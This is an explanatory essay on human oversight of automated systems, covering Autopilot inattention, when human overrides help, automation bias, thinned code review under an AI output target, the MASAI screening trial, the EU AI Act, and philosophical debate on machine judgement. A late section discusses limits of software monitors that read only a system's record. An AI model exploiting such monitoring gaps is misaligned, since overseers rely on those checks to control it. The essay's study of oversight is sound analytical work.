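The board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its force, and it named her inattention as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for failing to guard against a predictable lapse. The company had removed the second employee from its test cars some months earlier, and it rarely checked the recordings from the cameras pointed at its operators.

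Millions of ordinary drivers now have a similar job, because driver-assistance systems steer and brake while the driver remains responsible for watching the road. When the federal regulator closed its investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in 2024, it reported 59 crashes in which the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds beforehand, including 19 in which it had been visible for at least ten. An attentive driver can usually brake within two seconds. These cases are all crashes, so they do not show how often drivers stop paying attention.

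A small IIHS study from the same year recorded drivers whether or not they crashed. Fourteen people drove about 12,000 miles with Autopilot over a month and triggered nearly 3,900 attention warnings, or about one every three miles. They learned to respond to the warnings quickly, but some also learned to do other things between them. A warning that drivers can silence by touching the wheel checks only for contact with the wheel, which is easier to maintain than attention to the road.

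### When overriding the machine helps

Suppose a machine chooses between two options and is right with probability $a$. A person then reviews each choice, and overrides a share $w$ of the wrong ones and a share $r$ of the right ones. Together they are right with probability

$$a(1-r) + (1-a)w$$

This is better than the machine alone only if

$$\frac{w}{r} > \frac{a}{1-a}$$

If a machine is right 73% of the time, the person overseeing it must be at least 2.7 times as likely to override a wrong choice as a right one to avoid making results worse. If the machine is right 99% of the time, that figure rises to 99 times. An overseer who greatly improved an old system may therefore make a more accurate one worse with the same skill.

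*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences with Hedges' $g$, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone ($g = 0.64$), but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever did better ($g = -0.23$, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07).

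The result reversed when people were better at the task than the AI. The pairs then beat both the person and the AI working alone ($g = 0.46$). When the AI was the stronger party, adding a person lowered performance ($g = -0.54$). Two tasks from one of the experiments illustrate the difference:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
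| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The AI was equally accurate on the hotel-review and bird tasks. When people overrode it on hotel reviews, they introduced more errors than they corrected. On birds, they knew enough to recognise many of the AI's mistakes and accept many of its corrections. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

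The type of task also mattered. When choosing between fixed options, human-AI pairs did worse than the better of the two working alone ($g = -0.27$). Their apparent gain when creating content ($g = 0.19$) was not statistically significant. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference.

*Confirmation bias (2025)* points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect when limited to studies from 2022 and 2023. But the loss reappeared in an update on generative AI, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), with $g = -0.35$ across 171 results that included the AI alone. Pairs did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, though the researchers treat this as a lead for further experiments. AI agents selected the studies and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

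These averages do not justify removing people from safety-critical systems. The comparison picks the better party after the experiment, which a system's designer cannot do, and this tends to favor whichever party was luckier. The scores also generally give no extra weight to errors that injure people. If a missed error is 100 times as bad as a needless override, the ratio that an overseer of a 99%-accurate machine needs falls from 99 to about 1, so almost any real ability to spot dangerous outputs is worth having. This lower ratio applies only to overrides that make the system more cautious, which the "no" in Austin did not do.

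### Automation bias

People often accept a machine's output when other evidence should make them doubt it, a tendency called *automation bias*. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier (2026)* describes an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Their accuracy was normally about 80%, but it fell to between 20% and 45% when the suggestion was wrong. Even the most experienced radiologists were affected, though less than the others.

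A reader who is swayed by a machine's suggestions is a much weaker safeguard than their unaided accuracy implies. Suppose the machine is wrong on 1% of cases. If readers missed 20% of those errors, 0.2% of all cases would still end in a wrong verdict. If seeing the wrong suggestion leads them to miss 55–80% of the errors, the figure rises to 0.55–0.8%, and much of the benefit of a second opinion is lost.

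A more accurate AI can make human oversight worse. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes another experiment, in which recruiters with a high-quality AI read résumés less carefully and performed worse than recruiters whose AI was deliberately imperfect. Training people about AI does not reliably prevent this. Sánchez cites a trial in which a model's wrong advice still misled doctors who had received such training.

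People can also trust a machine too little. In a trial of written diagnostic cases that Sánchez reviews, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, doctors without it 74%, and the model alone 92%. Telling overseers to be more sceptical would reduce automation bias but also lead them to reject more good advice. They need a way to tell good advice from bad, such as a test they can run or information the machine did not have.

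### Code review under a productivity target

In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer proposed 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, by which time the company labelled about 90% of changes as AI-written.

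The supply of reviewers did not keep up. The number of changes grew 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled:

| Share of changes with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

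These percentages understate the shift because the total number of changes grew so much. They imply that roughly nine times as many changes as before had no human review. The number with a written comment still rose by about two thirds.

He and colleagues see evidence against a sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that the company merged fell from 91% to 85%, which they regard as essentially flat, and the share that reverted earlier changes fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

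Flat merge and revert rates are not good evidence that thinner review was just as effective. A high merge rate means little when reviewers have become more lenient. People revert code only after they notice a fault, so they have no reason yet to revert a function that will first fail in 2100. These measures also miss code that works but is hard to maintain, a common reason maintainers rejected code in METR's study. The flat figures have at least three possible explanations: the automated reviewers replaced the human ones well, the human reviewers had not been catching much, or the missed faults have yet to surface.

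AI-written changes were about as likely to get a human review as other changes by the same author in the same month. They received about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer from first review to merging. Review did become less thorough, but across the whole company, because there was more code to read.

The company was unusually keen on AI and put no limit on spending, so other firms may differ. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research (2026)* examined public code from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of changes without traceable AI use throughout the period. The rate for AI-written changes was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the analysis weighted contributors more fairly. Review fell most clearly for people who run fleets of agents. Reviewers checked about half of their changes in early 2024 but fewer than 30%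 later, or about 40% when the comparison included only projects active throughout.

### The MASAI screening trial

Swedish breast screening shows that human review can work well alongside a learned system. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial, an AI first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

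*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results for 105,934 women randomly assigned to AI-supported or standard reading. The main outcome was the rate of *interval cancers*, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one is due. These are the screening programme's most important false accepts.

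| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Cancers that screening detected (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of the interval-cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided beforehand that AI-supported reading would count as no worse if it raised the rate by less than 20%, and the upper limit of 1.18 met that criterion. Because the interval includes 1, the trial did not show that AI reduced interval cancers. The improvement in sensitivity was statistically significant, and radiologists had 44% fewer readings to do.

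Sánchez notes that none of the trial's analyses measured overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer. Detecting more cancers does not necessarily save lives, though it is usually good.

The trial tested the whole procedure, so it cannot show which part made the difference, but several features probably helped. The AI could reduce the number of readers to one but never to zero, and the remaining reader examined the original image, not a summary. In Norwegian screening data, the version of the software that MASAI used gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found. A single reader would have had to catch the rest, about one in eight. The procedure also saved work on the low-risk images, which left radiologists more time for the others.

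### What an overseer needs

Independent information matters most when the machine's confidence is high. The MASAI radiologists could see the AI's marks, which may have allowed some automation bias. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This did better than conventional reading. A code reviewer can do something similar by writing down what a patch should do before reading the agent's description.

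How long a person has to make a judgement depends on what the system does in the meantime. A car at 20 m/s travels 100 metres in the five seconds a distracted driver takes to understand the situation, whereas a car that requests help before pulling out round a delivery van can wait for the answer. Code reviewers have no such deadline for any single patch, but they also run short of time when patches arrive faster than they can read them.

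Overseers also need the authority to act on what they find. Austin's school district had clear recordings of the Waymo violations, but it could not make the company keep its cars off the road during school travel hours. A reviewer with formal authority to reject a patch may still have good reason not to do so if their employer counts merged changes.

Finally, human oversight helps only if the person's errors differ from the machine's. A remote assistant who looks through a car's cameras sees the same glare as the software and will miss the same hidden cyclist. But the assistant may know why a row of patrol cars is holding traffic on an empty freeway when the software does not. A person adds more in such a case than in measuring the gap between two cars, which software does faster and more exactly.

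### Legal duties of oversight

Article 14 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output and stop it, and developers must help them stay aware of automation bias. The article has a stricter rule for systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

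None of this applies yet. The National Law Review explains that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI inside regulated products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) says the delay gives standards bodies time to write the technical standards that developers will follow. Cars come under separate EU vehicle-approval law, so Article 14 will not directly bind the operator of a driverless taxi.

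Green (2021) argues that duties of this kind assume abilities that people lack. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* surveys 40 such policies and finds that the evidence does not support that assumption. Green also argues that these policies can make matters worse, because vendors and agencies can blame the human overseer for harm that the algorithm caused. Something similar happened outside government in the Tempe case, where prosecutors charged the operator but not Uber.

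Article 14 partly answers this objection by requiring developers to make oversight possible, instead of merely telling someone to watch. Another article of the Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. But neither article sets a maximum workload or a minimum time for each decision, and the software company's reviewers had too much work and too little time. *Automation bias in the AI Act* similarly criticises the Act's focus on developers for not adequately addressing design and context as causes of the bias. Making overseers aware of automation bias is also a weak remedy if doctors with AI training still follow wrong advice.

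Before an agency relies on human oversight, Green would require it to show that using the algorithm is appropriate and that evidence supports the proposed form of oversight. The public would then review that justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval. MASAI provided the kind of evidence he asks for, since it tested radiologists and software together on real patients.

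A company that relies on remote assistants could test them more cheaply by mixing recorded scenes with known answers into their ordinary work, including school buses with their stop arms out, and counting how often they wrongly tell the car to go. A regulator could then ask for that error rate before accepting human checks as part of a safety case.

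## Whether accurate verdicts amount to judgement

The learned systems described earlier that assess code still make many mistakes. But suppose a company tested a better one on cases unlike any in its training and found almost no errors. That system would have judgement under the working definition, which is the ability to reach reliable verdicts where no written rule or past example settles the matter. Several philosophers and engineers would still deny that it was judging, or that anyone could leave the verdict to it, and most of their reasons do not depend on its error rate.

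### Smith's case against reckoning

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher of computing, made his argument in a book and, more briefly, in *What's Still Lacking in Artificial Intelligence* (Scientific American, 2019). He begins by claiming that the world does not come divided into labelled objects. People divide it up in ways that suit their interests and projects, which he calls *registering* the world. Keer (2022), in *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again*, repeats his example of a group of islands, whose number depends on how small an outcrop can be and still count as an island.

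Early AI systems made logical deductions from symbols that programmers had defined. Neural networks find patterns in huge amounts of detail, and Smith thinks this is why they succeed where the older systems failed. But both kinds of system turn representations, such as sentences or pixel values, into other representations. He calls this reckoning, however well a system does it.

Judgement in Smith's sense concerns what a system's representations stand for. A system with judgement can tell how things appear from how they are, and treats the world as the authority when the two differ. In one of his examples, a user tells a computer to copy a file to the memory stick in slot A, and someone swaps the stick just before the copying starts. The computer writes to the wrong stick because it cannot distinguish the stick the user meant from whatever is in the slot. A programmer could make it check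 a serial number, but then it would write to any stick that reported that number.

The difference between right and wrong must also matter to the system, so it must have something at stake. Finally, it must be able to question its own categories. If a cup of coffee seemed to jump two inches into the air, Smith would suspect that he had blinked, that somebody had knocked the desk or that an earthquake had started. Because he knows that cups don't jump, he would treat the impression as a sign of a mistake and look for its source, which might be the way he was dividing up the world. He argues that no list of instructions can replace this ability, which is why people leave small children with an adult. A child left in charge might follow every instruction and still fail to prevent a disaster.

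Brian Cantwell Smith concludes that existing AI systems reckon and do not judge. According to Mitchell, in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, one of Smith's two great fears was that people would rely on reckoning in situations that require judgement.

### Which premises evidence could test

The requirement that a judge must care is a conceptual claim about what deserves to be called judgement, so a system with a perfect record would not refute it. The claim that today's systems care about nothing looks empirical, but there is no agreed test for caring. Keer, a sympathetic reader, could not always tell whether Smith was sketching a definite mechanism or leaving room for a future theory.

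His claim that no current approach comes close to judgement is partly empirical, and he made it in 2019, before the boom in large language models. Mitchell, who writes about AI and was a friend of his, thinks the claim is still true. She argues that language models learn from text in which people have already registered the world, and that they have no self for which anything is at stake. She presents the point about the self as her own view and does not report a test of either claim.

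The premise that matters for safety is that systems which don't care about the truth will go wrong where people most need judgement. This is an empirical claim, and the coffee cup example suggests how to test it. Engineers already build filters that compare each sensor reading with a physical model and discard readings inconsistent with it. Such a filter would reject a reading that showed the cup jumping, without caring about anything. But it would not check whether the physical model was wrong, and only experiments can show how often a learned system would.

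### The regress of rules

In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Immanuel Kant argued that knowing a rule is not enough to know which cases fall under it. A second rule might help, but someone would have to apply that rule too, and a third would raise the same problem. At some point a person has to recognise that a case fits without another rule, and Kant called this ability judgement.

Britain's rule on solid white lines is hard to make precise because each clarification can require another. A driver may cross the line to pass a stationary vehicle "if necessary". If an engineer adds that passing is necessary when the vehicle will not move within 30 seconds, the car has to predict whether it will move. Another rule might say that a van stays put while its driver delivers a parcel, but then the car needs a rule for recognising a delivery.

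Ludwig Wittgenstein returned to the problem in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). He imagined a pupil who learns to count up in twos and does so correctly as far as 1,000, but then continues with 1,004, 1,008 and 1,012. When the teacher objects, the pupil insists that he is going on in the same way. His earlier answers do fit a rule of adding 2 up to 1,000 and 4 after that, and he can misunderstand any further explanation the teacher gives. Wittgenstein concluded that there must be a way of following a rule without interpreting it, which people acquire through training and a shared practice.

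### Does the regress apply to learned systems?

The programmer of a rule-based program ends this regress with a test that the computer can carry out without interpretation, such as whether the van's speed has been zero for 30 seconds. But the test may not match the purpose of the rule, since a car waiting at a red light also passes it. The argument therefore still counts against the hope that a long enough rulebook could replace judgement.

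Training adjusts a learned system's weights so that it responds to a new scene directly, without having to look up a rule for recognising deliveries. Wittgenstein's account of people also ends with trained responses, and Kant thought that people sharpen their judgement through examples and practice. So the regress gives no reason to think that people can apply a concept to new cases but learned systems cannot. If anything, it helps explain why developers use examples where they cannot write adequate rules.

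Génova, Moreno and González (2023), in *Machine Ethics*, see less difference between the two kinds of system. They define a computational machine as a device that follows a set of rules, and they object to reducing ethics to rules, whether a programmer writes them or a machine learns them. A computer does run a neural network by exact arithmetic, but the arithmetic steps are not rules about vans that the system has to interpret, just as the chemistry of nerve cells is not a rule that a driver follows.

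Their stronger point is that training always involves a moral theory, at least implicitly, because somebody decides which behaviour to reward. Training determines what a model will do in the next case, but not whether that is right. The pupil is wrong because of how everyone else counts, and a driving model is wrong when it departs from what the responsible people or the law accept. People also help to set these standards. A driver can argue in court that crossing the line was necessary, and the ruling may affect later cases. If the car is driverless, its maker has to make that argument, though the car can supply a recording.

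*The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) develops a related argument from mathematical logic. A consistent formal system that is strong enough for arithmetic, and whose rules a machine could list, cannot prove its own consistency. In 1939 Alan Turing studied what happens when a statement of the system's consistency is added as a new axiom and the step is repeated for each new system. Adding the axiom is mechanical, but no mechanical test can always tell which ways of continuing the series are valid. Li and colleagues think that software which monitors an AI system faces a similar limit. If two runs leave identical records but the system kept to its goal in only one, a monitor that reads only the record must give both the same verdict, so it will be wrong about one.

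This limit applies equally to a person who reads only the record. In Li and colleagues' example, a paper cites another paper that may not exist. Judgement can't settle whether it exists from the citation alone, but a literature search can, and software can run the search. The monitor lacks information, which is a different problem from lacking judgement. Li and colleagues accept that software can do the checking once people have validated it, and they argue for keeping people involved on grounds of authority.

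### Who answers for a correct verdict

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that even if an AI system could verify its outputs perfectly, high-stakes work would still need a person who understands the content and accepts responsibility for its use. They make this point in only a few sentences and cite other work in support.

Li and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by asking who may set or change a system's goals. They call the person or institution with that authority the *principal*. Software can propose goals, give advice and check whether work meets a goal. But it cannot authorise a new goal, even when it is right, because people confer that authority through institutions. They also want a person to sign off wherever the rules require someone to be accountable, as the rules may in medicine, the courts and the release of safety-critical engineering.

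Their own model of checking shows how this differs from a concern about accuracy. Suppose each step of a task is right with probability at least $p$, provided the earlier steps were right. If the principal wants a probability of at least $\tau$ that a stretch of work contains no errors, the longest stretch between checks is

$$L^* = \left\lfloor \frac{\ln \tau}{\ln p} \right\rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. With $\tau = 0.5$, a system that is right on 95% of steps needs a check every 13 steps, and one that is right on 99.9% needs a check every 692. A perfect system would need no checks for errors, but somebody would still have to decide what it was for and answer for what it did.

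Courts can assign that responsibility without deciding whether a machine can judge. Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger that he could claim a discounted fare after his trip, although the airline did not allow this. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, but a Canadian tribunal rejected this argument in 2024. The airline would also have been responsible for the chatbot's statement if it had been correct.

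A responsible agent can also be wrong. Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, thought the AI of the time was nowhere near being responsible, but did not rule out that a machine might one day be. He expected such a machine to make mistakes, as responsible people do, because all reasoning relies on a simplified model of the world. Making somebody answerable may reduce errors by giving them a reason to look more carefully, but this depends on their incentives and on how much a person can practically check.

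### Replies from reliable conduct

For someone crossing in front of a driverless car, how the car behaves may be all that matters. Pamuk (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and the problem of judgment*, calls Smith's idea of judgement highly idealised and argues that it is less helpful in deciding where to use AI than he suggests. People often fall short of his ideal too. On this view, the practical question is how often a person and a machine would each make mistakes in a particular kind of decision, and how much harm those mistakes would do. If driverless cars injure fewer children than human drivers do, the fact that the cars don't care about children is a poor reason to ban them.

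People also assess one another by conduct. A driving examiner watches how a candidate drives but cannot measure how much the candidate cares. Smith himself observed that people usually accept a program because it has worked reliably for a long time, and that they also describe other people as reliable rather than correct.

But an examiner can pass a new driver in less than an hour only because people already know a lot about how other people behave. Someone who slows down for one child will very probably slow down for the next, even in the rain or in an unfamiliar town. Caring about children may be part of what makes the driver predictable. Nobody has comparable background knowledge about a neural network, so an hour of equally good driving is much weaker evidence. It is reasonable to judge both by their conduct, but an examiner would need to observe far more of the machine's driving before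 passing it.

Institutions can also hold someone other than the tool responsible. Air Canada was held responsible for its chatbot, and California sends notices of noncompliance to the manufacturer of a driverless car. This is compatible with the accountability argument, since Li and colleagues want a person or institution to be responsible rather than the machine. They add that whoever takes responsibility must have real control over the system.

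### When the specification is wrong

Smith's 1985 essay opens with a difficult case for all these replies. On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The people who met to assess the threat decided that an attack was very unlikely because the system was new, international tensions were not especially high, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. The radar had detected the rising moon, which the designers had not allowed for.

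He argues that a formal proof would probably not have exposed the problem, because the program and its specification would both have relied on a model of the world that left out the moon. Nancy Leveson, a software safety specialist, writes in a column quoted in egdaylight's post about the essay that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements". If she is even roughly right, safety often depends on whether somebody questions the specification.

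This makes it harder to say what reliable conduct is. Testers measure reliability by comparing verdicts with a standard, and at Thule the standard was at fault. The specification counted such radar echoes as missiles, so by that standard the system was right and the people who overruled it were wrong. A tester can score the case the other way only by already knowing that the specification should not be followed. Reliable conduct can therefore be enough for safety only if it includes noticing when a specification does not fit the situation. People expect this of one another. As Smith points out, a soldier who murders civilians can face a court martial even if he was following orders.

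Testers could measure part of this ability by planting faults in specifications, such as a leap-year rule without the exception for century years, and counting how often a coding agent objects to the faulty specifications and how often it objects to sound ones. But testers can plant only the kinds of fault they have thought of, and designers can miss some kinds entirely, as the designers of the Thule system did when they failed to account for radar echoes from the moon.

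The people at Thule are also hard to assess by their conduct, because they got a single case right that someone who dismissed every alarm would also have got right. Their reasons are better evidence of judgement. Khrushchev's presence in New York was relevant to how likely an attack was, and they would presumably have taken the alarm more seriously if he had been in Moscow during a crisis. Researchers can test a model directly for this sensitivity to relevant facts by changing one fact at a time and checking whether the verdict changes when it should. They can repeat the test thousands of times, which they could never do with a person.

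Assigning responsibility to an institution helps least in a case like this. A tribunal can order an airline to compensate a passenger, but nobody could have undone a nuclear launch. It can also be hard to tell who is responsible. Smith describes a chain in which the people want peace, the President takes this to mean a strong defence, the Defense Department takes that to mean nuclear weapons, and at the end a technician writes a program to distinguish two volts from four. Everyone in the chain may do what they were asked without anyone checking whether the result serves peace.

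A law could name one responsible party in advance, but that party could prevent a disaster only if it had time to question the alarm. Smith was writing about proposed systems that would decide within seconds whether to launch. He thought that giving a person only those few seconds to decide should worry people for much the same reasons, so he suggested, among other things, using treaties to slow the weapons down.

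### What further measurement could settle

Researchers could narrow the disagreement about whether systems that care about nothing fail more often in unfamiliar cases by measuring how often these systems notice faulty specifications and impossible sensor readings. Smith's practical warning would be much weaker if they noticed these problems as often as experienced people do, and stronger if they missed them while doing well on ordinary cases. Researchers could also test whether a named person who has to sign off a decision catches more errors than an anonymous reviewer with the same workload.

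None of these results would show whether a system has to care in order to judge. Someone who agrees with Smith can accept any error rate and still call the system extremely good at reckoning rather than judgement. A defender of the working definition can reply that the remaining dispute is only about what "judgement" means.

Measurement also cannot determine who should have the authority to set a system's goals. Li and colleagues leave society to judge whether a principal's standard is legitimate. A fleet of driverless cars could follow its operator's standard without error, and residents could still object that nobody had asked them how long a car should wait behind a delivery van.
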